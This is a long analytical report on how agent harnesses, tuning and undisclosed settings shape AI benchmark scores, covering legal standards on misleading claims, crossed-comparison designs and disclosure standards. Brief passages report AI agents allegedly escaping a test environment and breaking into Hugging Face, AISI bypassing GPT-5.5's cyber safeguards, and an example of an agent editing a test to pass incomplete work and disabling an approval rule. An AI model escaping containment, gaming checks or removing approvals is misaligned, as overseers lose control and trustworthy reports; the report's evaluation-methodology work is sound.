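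Some researchers use "misrepresentation" without implying fault. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that often test outdated models and then draw conclusions about AI in general. A footnote to the title explains that "misrepresentation" refers to a broad pattern of mismatched claims and does not imply bad faith or intent by individual researchers. They blame reporting norms and incentives, and decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example. In this sense, a literature can misrepresent what AI can do even if every author in it is honest. Accusing a particular company of misrepresentation normally implies fault, so critics should say which meaning they intend.

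### Three legal standards

American law has several rules about misleading statements that could apply to a test score. They differ in whom they protect and in how much the speaker's state of mind matters:

| | What it prohibits | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deception test | Claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice | No intent needed |
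| Securities Rule 10b-5 | False statements and half-truths that matter to investors | Intent to deceive, or in most courts extreme recklessness |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models | No violation if made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |

The FTC's test resembles the four-premise argument without the premise about knowledge. The FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression, and judges a claim aimed at a specialised group by what that group knows. It would therefore judge a score less strictly in a paper for machine-learning engineers than in a television advertisement. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and fine print may not be enough either.

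The FTC requires a seller to disclose a useful fact only if omitting it would make a claim, or a reasonable expectation, misleading. Information about a product's performance is likely to count as important. The FTC also presumes that an omitted fact was important if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary buyers would need it to judge the product. The seller's knowledge can therefore help prove the case, though it isn't required.

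In 2025 the FTC applied this law to an accuracy figure for an AI product, in a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the detector to work only on academic writing, and that independent testing on general text found it 53% accurate. In a similar case under Texas law in 2024, the state's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 for software that summarises hospital records. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose what such metrics mean and how it calculates them.

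Both cases settled without a court ruling on the merits, and neither involved an undisclosed harness around a general-purpose model. But they show that authorities will treat a percentage in AI marketing as a factual claim that the seller must be able to support. A launch score that depends on unusual conditions seems open to the same challenge if buyers would reasonably expect it to hold in ordinary use.

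Rule 10b-5 applies to statements made in connection with the sale of securities, including shares in private companies. It prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert.

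A developer that tells investors its model leads a coding benchmark by 72% to 69%, and omits that it tuned only its own model, may have told a half-truth, whereas one that publishes no coding score has only stayed silent. Investors would still have to show that the omitted fact was important given everything else they knew about the company, such as its revenue and costs. A three-point lead on one benchmark often would not be important enough, but a hidden test result that was likely to delay a major product would be much more likely to qualify. Investors would also have to prove intent or recklessness, which excludes ordinary errors and most negligence.

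The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, has acted under related provisions over an undisclosed part of an AI system. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its voice software removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. The Commission found that most orders had needed human help. The case concerned hidden labour and a claim about automation rather than a hidden prompt and a test score, but investors had still been told that software did work that people were doing.

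**SB 53**, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is the most specific of the three. It bars developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

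An inflated coding score or a flattering refusal rate on everyday medical questions would normally fall outside this clause. The weak-harness example could fall within it if the developer cited the 10% result as evidence that its model posed no catastrophic cyber risk. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only when the model did not materially contribute to that harm, which limits a developer's ability to argue that the real danger comes from attack software built around the model.

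The exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness. An honest error after proper checks would probably qualify. A sincere but careless claim might not, because a developer that never tried a larger budget could struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable. Legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even the original maximum would be small for a company with billions in revenue, so the law's effect may depend more on publicity and court orders than on fines.

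SB 53's future is uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed strengthening California's rules with baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). Federal politicians, however, have tried to limit state AI laws. President Trump issued an order against them in December 2025 (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). A bipartisan draft House bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years, while requiring large developers to disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

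### Lawsuits over safety assurances

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but does not mention SB 53. The alleged deception concerns how OpenAI contained its models, so the case may not settle how courts would treat a test score.

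One allegation does resemble a half-truth. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether the smaller number misled anyone depends on how OpenAI presented it. The statement "We have described 27 incidents" would be true, but readers could reasonably take an unqualified list of 27 to be complete. A launch table that shows six favourable benchmarks out of eight raises the same issue. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also described the company's response to the incident as extensive and transparent.

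A suit by Florida comes closer to test results, using error rates measured by outsiders to argue that OpenAI's assurances about ChatGPT were false. One study cited in the complaint found errors or misrepresentations in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The test score is evidence against the company's statements, not one of the statements in dispute. If courts accept such evidence, they will have to consider how the outsiders ran their tests. A defendant could object that a weak setup made its product look worse, just as critics object that developers' setups make products look better.

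### Best effort, competition and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to publish tuned scores. A customer with its own engineers will also tune its prompts and tools, so it learns more from a best-effort score than from one in a bare harness. Zhang and colleagues, who recommend shared harnesses as one valid method, concede that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. If regulators or leaderboards banned tuned scores, readers would lose useful information about what a model can do. None of these reasons justifies omitting a label that says a score was tuned.

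The lack of settled conventions also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. If one company reports 66% from a plain harness while its rivals report tuned scores of 70% or more, its model will look worse than it is. Disclosing tuning when rivals don't could have a similar effect, since buyers may discount the only score that comes with a warning. Companies might therefore stay silent without meaning to deceive anyone, which makes it fairer to criticise the common practice than to single out one company for following it. This excuse is weaker for a company that has both plain and tuned scores, because it can publish both and lose nothing in the comparison.

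Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A harness may take months to build, and a rival could copy a good system prompt in minutes. xAI made a comparable argument about training data in its lawsuit against a California disclosure law, describing training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Publishing the harness from a dangerous-capability test could also help attackers. OpenAI's recommendations for evaluation reports make an exception for security and confidentiality.

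But readers can judge most scores without seeing the code if they know whether the harness was the developer's own, whether customers get it, how many attempts it made, and whether rivals' models had similar treatment. SB 53 offers a precedent for withholding secrets while disclosing the rest. Developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents the law requires, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could similarly state that its 72% launch score came from an unreleased harness with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, withhold the prompts, and keep the complete configuration in case an auditor or a court later needs it.

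## How third parties can separate the model from its harness

A developer can disclose that a score came from its own harness without revealing how much the harness contributed. Outside evaluators can measure that contribution only by running the model in other harnesses or running the harness with other models.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose model A scores 72% in its developer's harness and model B scores 66% in its own developer's harness. If A would also score 72% in B's harness, and B would score 66% in A's, the harnesses make no difference and A is six points better. But an evaluator who ran the two missing pairings might find this instead:

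| | A's harness | B's harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 64 | 68 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Average | 71 | 65 | 68 |

Both models average 68% across the two harnesses, while the harness averages differ by six points. On average, the harness therefore accounts for all of A's published lead. Readers could not tell from the two published scores alone whether the lead came from the model or the harness.

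The interaction for each pairing is its score minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. For A in its own harness, that is

72 − 68 − 71 + 68 = +1

It is also +1 for B in its own harness, and −1 for the other two pairings. Each model therefore scores one point higher in its own harness than the averages predict. Because the models tie on average, this difference decides the ranking, and each model leads by two points in its own harness. A customer who has settled on one of the harnesses should choose the model that does better in it.

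The interaction between model and harness is harder to measure than the harness's average effect. Moving to A's harness adds eight points for A and four for B, an average of six. With 500 tasks, one run per pairing and a correlation of 0.7 between runs, the standard error is about 1.1 points for that average and about 2.3 for the four-point difference between the gains. The harness effect would be clear, but the interaction could be chance. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the harness effect would take about four times as much data.

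### Five comparison designs

Evaluators can choose among several designs, which answer different questions and vary in cost. A "set of runs" here means one model attempting every task once in one setup:

| Design | What it shows | Sets of runs for five models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harness | How the models rank in that harness | 5 |
| Crossed comparison with five harnesses | Average effects of models and harnesses, and their interaction | 25 |
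| Removing each of six harness parts in turn | What each part adds to the others, for each model | 35 |
| Best effort for each model | What each model can achieve after a given amount of tuning | 5, plus the tuning |
| Score plotted against effort | Whether scores have levelled off and whether the ranking depends on effort | 5 for token budgets, more for tuning |

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At that price, comparing five models on a shared harness costs about $1,750 to $2,500, and the crossed comparison costs about $8,750 to $12,500, before any repeat runs.

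**A shared harness** removes one source of difference, but the results hold only for that harness. In the invented example, an evaluator would rank A first or B first depending on which harness they chose. The results also depend on the budget. When Scale Labs introduced SWE-bench Pro, it ran all models in SWE-agent, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 23.3%. Each task was limited to $2 and 50 turns, and Scale AI later said these limits had reduced the models' performance. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with 250 turns and no cost limit, although the reasoning setting may also have changed.

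**A crossed comparison** is the only one of the five that measures the interaction between whole harnesses and models. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the nine-pairing coding experiment, say the smallest valid version uses two models and two harnesses and keeps the task order, computing environment, scoring program and stopping rules fixed. They recommend counting ranking reversals as well as reporting the size of the interaction, because its size doesn't determine whether a ranking reverses.

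**Removing one part at a time** shows why a harness helps, but it can miss parts that do the same job. Suppose a self-check and a rollback feature catch mostly the same mistakes. Removing either might lower the score by one point, while removing both lowers it by eight. An evaluator would have to test all 64 combinations of six parts on each model to find every such overlap.

**Best effort for each model** means tuning a separate harness for each one. Epoch AI warns that this risks tuning to the test and makes models hard to compare. Equal tuning budgets and held-out tasks reduce both problems. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable procedure, although the paper uses it to compare how well AI models improve harnesses. The model doing the tuning sees full transcripts for development tasks but only a total score for a separate validation set. It may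 request up to 100 evaluations on each, and a server scores the final harness on hidden tasks. An evaluator could give each model under test the same allowance, though this would not give everyone equal knowledge of how a model works best.

**Plotting score against effort** can require only one set of runs when effort is measured in tokens. For each token count on the curve, METR counts any run that had not finished by then as a failure. This may understate scores at low token counts, because an agent told it has 8 million tokens may work more slowly than one told it has only 1 million. When effort is measured in engineering time, the evaluator needs a new set of runs on held-out tasks at every stage of tuning.

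### Which decisions the harness makes

A shared harness can also hide differences between models by handling the work that would reveal them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent must collect trade records from a faulty data service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. In the original version, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

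The researchers defined three harness levels according to who makes the important decisions:

- **L0:** The harness retries failed requests, fetches every page, cleans the data and submits it.
- **L1:** The harness handles the pages and the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault.
- **L2:** The model makes all these decisions and writes out the cleaned records itself.

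The original scorer was also faulty. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, so invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. The researchers therefore tested both L0 and L2 with the original scorer and with one that compares the submission with the true records. They ran seven models on one task, five times in each harness.

At L0, all seven models submitted identical data and tied under both scorers. At L2, four models submitted perfect data, but the original scorer gave them scores from 0.768 to 0.948. It also gave 0.523 to Llama 3.3 70B, whose records were all wrong. Only L2 with the new scorer separated the models correctly, with scores from 0 to 1. Fixing the benchmark required changing both the harness and the scorer.

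L2 still doesn't isolate a model's judgement. Llama fetched about 83% of the rows at L1 but submitted nothing usable at L2, where it also had to write out the full set of records. L1 was meant to separate these skills, but no model chose to skip in 120 runs, so L1 provided no information about their judgement. Giving the model more responsibility makes more of the score depend on the model, but not necessarily on the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

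Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a benchmark supports a claim about a model's ability only if the harness leaves the relevant decisions to the model. Otherwise, they say, the evaluator should either return those decisions to the model or report the result as the performance of the whole system. They also tested the four harnesses that come with TAU-bench. Switching between them changed one model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, but this was in a single trial and the differences were not statistically significant.

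### Estimating the split from public leaderboards

Public leaderboards already contain many pairings of models and harnesses. Ge and colleagues combined results from four coding benchmarks to estimate a separate ability for each. They adapted item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In their version, the probability that model m in harness s solves task j is

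P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ))

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ the harness's ability and βⱼ the task's difficulty. For example, they estimate Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.607, Claude Code at −0.713 and another harness, ForgeCode, at 0.769. On a task of difficulty 2, the formula predicts that Opus would succeed 47% of the time in Claude Code and 80% in ForgeCode.

If a leaderboard has tested models A and B in the same third harness, the gap between their scores there estimates the difference between the models. An evaluator can then attribute the rest of the gap between their published scores to their developers' harnesses. This could spare the evaluator from running each model in the other developer's harness, as long as the difference between the models doesn't depend on the harness.

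To test the estimates, Ge and colleagues predicted results for model-harness pairings they had left out. All the models and harnesses in these pairings appeared elsewhere in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, the method gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% when predicting from each task's average success rate. Their estimates of model ability also had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from runs in a single harness, Terminus 2. The correlation is weaker support than it appears, because both sets of estimates used the Terminus 2 runs and the average model had been tested in only about three harnesses.

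The harness estimates are less reliable. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appeared only once, which left little basis for separating their effects from those of the models they ran with. The formula also has no interaction term, so in the two-by-two example it would rate A and B about equal even though each wins in its own harness. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption of independence may fail as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses. They also had to exclude every agent whose underlying model was undisclosed.

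### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

The right design depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a setup for each:

| Claim | Recommended setup |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task under strong elicitation | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
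| One system outperforms another in a controlled comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack for that attacker, within a stated budget |

Under this scheme, scores of 72% and 66% from the developers' own harnesses could support claims about what each system can do, but not a controlled comparison of the models. Claims about safeguards may require a harness built for the attack. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found an attack that bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and used Codex to build a harness that applied the attack throughout long conversations. Single-prompt tests could have missed how effective it became.

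An evaluator with a fixed set of harnesses can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running every model in every harness, which gives a crossed comparison. If each model runs only in the harness that suits it best, the scores again combine the two effects.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its advice. It asks evaluators to run its own models in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use them there. But it also suggests Codex's command-line version as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This could favour OpenAI's models if OpenAI trained them with Codex's tools, and OpenAI could update the harness to suit each new release. Codex is open source, so evaluators could at least inspect it and keep using a fixed version.

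The results from Harness-Bench show how much this choice could matter. OpenAI's models did not do best in Codex on the benchmark's general tasks. But Yao and colleagues also ran 26 tasks that involved images or other non-text material, with these average scores:

| | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.1 | 72.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.2 | 76.7 |

OpenAI's Sol leads Kimi by about 41 points in Codex but trails it by 12 in OpenClaw. GLM-5.3-Flash, from a Chinese rival, scored highest of any model in Codex, so that harness does not simply give OpenAI's models an advantage. With 26 tasks and one run each, smaller gaps could be noise, but the reversal between Sol and Kimi is by itself a good reason not to rely on a single harness.

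### The problem of a neutral harness

A simple harness can still put some models at a disadvantage, even though it contains little that anyone could tune. Developers train models with particular tools and formats, and a model may do badly when a harness replaces them.

*CoTrace* (2026) trained a model and its harness together. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a command line, the version trained on example solutions solved 24.7% of a smaller SWE-bench test, ten points less than the base model. In the harness developed with it, the same version solved 35.0%, and the number of tasks on which it submitted no repair fell from 155 to 64. An outsider using only mini-SWE-agent would have concluded that the training had badly damaged the model, when much of the loss came from the mismatch between model and harness.

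*DCAS* (2026) tested four open models in four harnesses and found that each did worse in at least one harness it had not been trained with. It attributes the problem to training, because the untrained base models scored comparably across harnesses. This overstates the role of training, since one of those base models ranged from 8.0% to 29.0%, so some harnesses evidently suited it much better than others before any of this training.

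Evidence is mixed on whether leading commercial models perform better in their developers' own harnesses. Ursekar and colleagues tested how well five models improved other agents, using each developer's harness and two shared ones, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The developer's harness gave a better result than OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and a better result than mini-SWE-agent in only 6. However, Yao and colleagues cite AgencyBench, a benchmark on which proprietary models did best in their developers' own systems. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, four models' completion rates were 2 to 29 percentage points higher in their developers' harnesses than in OpenClaw. The gap shrank to 6 points or less once the researchers added written guidance on the tools and the work. Clear instructions can therefore make a shared harness fairer, at least for some tasks.

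Tuning a harness with one model does not always disadvantage other models. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned one with GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it helped all six other models tested. GLM-5 gained 23 points, while GPT-5.3-Codex itself gained 8. On security tasks, *Reinforcement Building* (2026) found that a harness built for one model raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Evaluators therefore can't predict the direction of the bias just from knowing which model a harness's designers used.

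METR chooses among a few reusable harnesses for each model instead of using the same one for all. In its preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either harness for both models would have favoured one of them.

Epoch AI uses a simple loop and has tried to make the tools fair. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page says every model gets a command line, an Anthropic-style file editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying changes. Epoch AI chose these tools because other developers often adopt them too, but the harness may still disadvantage a model trained with different ones. When Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. A standard harness needs version numbers, or readers may mistake an upgrade for progress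 in the models.

SWE-bench's leaderboard has a separate section that compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives them only a command line. This harness no longer lowers scores much on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% for the top three models using it as of September 2026. These scores differ by only a few tasks, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between leading models in any harness.

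SWE-bench Pro began with a common harness, SWE-agent, but keeping one over time has proved difficult. By September 2026, according to the software vendor Morph, Scale's leaderboard labelled its top three results as run with mini-SWE-agent, so differences between those scores and older ones may reflect the harness as well as the model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs the same benchmark in Terminus-2, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Each organisation can rank models fairly within its own harness, but scores from the two tables aren't directly comparable.

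No harness is neutral for every model, so a sensible compromise is to choose two or three quite different ones in advance and run every model in all of them. A lead that holds in every harness is much better evidence about the models than a larger lead in one. If the ranking changes between harnesses, the evaluator can report that instead of hiding it in an average.

### What outside evaluators need

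**Access to the model** must cover the exact version and reasoning setting behind the published score. To test unreleased models, METR also has to set up access controls and work out unfamiliar behaviour in the connection. For open models, it needs a host that runs the model correctly and does not keep METR's private test tasks. The terms of access can limit a tester's independence. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

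Evaluators need access to the harness to run a crossed comparison. If the developer will not publish the code, it could supply a sealed copy that evaluators can run but not read. The copy would have to accept other companies' models and, if evaluators wanted to test parts of the harness separately, let them turn parts off.

Even if the code is sealed, running A's harness with B's model through B's API would reveal A's prompts to B's developer, because a harness sends its instructions to the model as text. Evaluators could avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines. For closed models, they would need either an agreement that the provider will not keep or inspect the requests, or a secure computing environment that both companies trust.

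**Transcripts** help evaluators find out why a score changed. Without them, a model that keeps calling a missing tool can look like one that cannot solve the task. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning for some evaluations since GPT-5. Transcripts can also reveal a secret system prompt, so a developer may want to remove the prompt before sharing them, but then evaluators could not check whether it contained hints about the test.

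**A budget** has to cover repeated runs as well as the first set. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. Three repeats of the crossed comparison priced earlier would cost $26,250 to $37,500. Yao and colleagues paid much less in Harness-Bench, an average of about $0.25 per attempt at a task. Evaluators also have to decide whether an equal budget means equal spending or equal numbers of steps. The two would give quite different comparisons, because Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw with GPT-5.6 Sol.

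Even with these methods, evaluators cannot separate a model from instructions that its provider secretly adds. Suppose a provider attaches a hidden prompt to every request, and it raises the model's score by three points in every harness. An evaluator running a crossed comparison would credit those points to the model, having never tested it without the prompt. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the prompt's effect from the model's. If the provider changed the prompt between runs, the evaluator might mistake the effect for a new model version or ordinary noise.

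Hidden changes in how a provider runs a model cause similar problems. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting whether a host has compressed a model to save money require a correct local copy for comparison and settings that many providers don't expose. Outsiders normally have no such copy of a closed model. They can still compare the services that customers receive, if the provider treats test accounts like ordinary ones. To make claims about the model itself, they would need the weights, access without added instructions, or the provider's word that it adds none.

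## What evaluation reports disclose and what they should disclose

Few readers will rerun a test in a second harness, so most depend on what the original report discloses. Three recent audits of disclosure covered academic papers, the papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, and AI companies. Each found that details needed to interpret a score are often missing.

### Academic papers

In the largest audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model screened the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding.

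Gringras and Salahshoor looked for what they call the publication elicitation gap, the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The gap has three parts. The model may be out of date, it may be a cheaper version of a stronger model, and the researchers may not report how they set it up.

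For the first two parts, the audit used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers do not give a test date, so the audit usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the models tested do lag behind, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

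For the third part, Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of 4,766 papers:

| Information | Share of relevant papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Reporting also varies by field. Test dates appear in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, and none of the 705 education papers reported every applicable setting.

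The effects of several undisclosed settings may multiply. If each of nine settings limits a model to 95% of what it could otherwise achieve, the combined result is 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, it is 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that this calculation treats the settings as independent, whereas in practice a good harness can partly make up for a weak prompt.

The audit has limits. About half of the papers with accessible full text are medical, compared with 28% of the rest, so they are not typical. The audit also records only whether researchers described their prompting, so a paper with a very poor prompt can pass. And it cannot show whether a better setup would have reversed any paper's conclusion. The omissions are more serious, however, because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

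### Papers that introduce benchmarks

A much smaller audit began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which to cite. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, then scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static tests. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas:

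| | Agent benchmarks | Static tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper received full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified the exact software environment. Several gave only a label, which the environment's owner can later attach to different software. Removing the harness score lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi think that score pulls the average down. Most of the gap comes from the other areas.

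One person did all the scoring, and some of the marks look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper got half marks for model settings because it did not name the software that ran its open model, while AgentBench got full marks despite the same omission. MBPP, a static test, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computation used in training, but the SWE-bench paper also reported this and got zero. If MBPP had got zero too, the average for static tests would have fallen to 0.59. The gap between the two groups is therefore only a rough estimate, and twelve papers are too few to support strong conclusions about the whole field.

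The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that harnesses should record their settings automatically, which they expect to work better than asking reviewers to notice what is missing.

### AI companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to whistleblower protections. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed in 2025, so the fall does not reflect only changes in the companies' behaviour.

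Few of the indicators concern test setups. Three cover whether a company publishes the code and prompts needed to reproduce its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Another covers overlap between the training data and the tests, which no company disclosed adequately. Wan and colleagues write that companies publish many evaluation results, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

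Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all fell in a middle group of seven companies with an average score of 36. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two it missed, a reward programme for reporting security flaws and a policy on keeping user data, are unrelated to test scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google and OpenAI wrote their own transparency reports, while the index team compiled Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own generally scored higher, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is not a result of the index team compiling its report. The index assessed Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, but the companies may have disclosed more or less about their 2026 models.

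### What the proposed standards cover

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a test setup. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the nine-pairing coding experiment, designed a Harness Card with seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logs, verification and permissions. Gringras and Salahshoor's VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist for academic papers. In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a portable specification with 15 mandatory fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published a machine-readable file, or manifest, for recording a single result.

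These standards overlap, but each leaves gaps:

| Information | Mistake it helps prevent | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Taking an older or smaller model for the newest one | VERSIO-AI, portable specification, manifest |
| Test date | Treating two versions sold under one name as the same model | VERSIO-AI, manifest |
| Reasoning setting | Taking a low setting for a weak model | VERSIO-AI |
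| Standing instructions | Crediting the model with help from a prompt | Portable specification, manifest |
| Tools | Taking a missing tool for a missing skill | All four |
| Context handling | Taking lost information for poor reasoning | Harness Card, portable specification |
| Step or time limits | Taking an exhausted budget for inability | Harness Card, portable specification, manifest |
| Number of attempts | Taking the best of many attempts for a single one | VERSIO-AI, manifest |
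| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | Comparing scores from different tests | Manifest |
| Tokens and cost | Taking an expensive search for a better model | Manifest |
| Changes during the run | Assuming that the agent kept its original tools and rules | Portable specification |

The Harness Card is the most useful of the four for explaining why two harnesses gave different results. Zhang and colleagues used one to report that their "full" harness limited the context to 32,000 tokens, retrieved five older steps by keyword search, tried a failed tool call up to three times and could return to an earlier state. A reader could compare those settings with another harness's line by line. But the card has no entry for the model's version or reasoning setting, and its minimum fields do not include the system prompt.

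VERSIO-AI is easier to use. It proposes that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three essential items: the exact model version, a claim that matches the level of model tested, and whether reasoning was on. It estimates that these would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. However, the checklist's separate explanatory document lists the model version and test date as the essential items, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled. Requiring all four items would be better. Providers can change the model behind a name, so a date helps even when the model name is correct, and the reasoning setting can change the score on the same day.

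The portable specification adds records of what changed while the agent worked. Gertler and colleagues give an example in which an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. A description of the harness at release would show none of this, so their specification requires a record of the starting configuration, each important change with who requested and authorised it, and the final configuration. For an ordinary benchmark run with a fixed harness, most of these records would repeat the release description.

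STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers reports on chemical and biological tests. It recommends that developers describe the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, how human experts performed, and how the results affected decisions. Disclosing the safeguards is especially important because a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. The experts' results show whether the model's score is high enough to worry about. The standard comes with a three-page template.

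None of the four forms in the table has a field for the number of setups the team tried, the tasks it used for tuning, or whether customers receive the harness. VERSIO-AI covers the type and version of any comparison system, but not whether that system received equal tuning. Readers need these facts to allow for luck and unequal tuning, so any standard for published scores should include them.

### Legal and official requirements

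The law on misleading statements applies to what a developer chooses to claim. A few newer rules require developers to document or publish certain information, but none requires a complete description of a harness.

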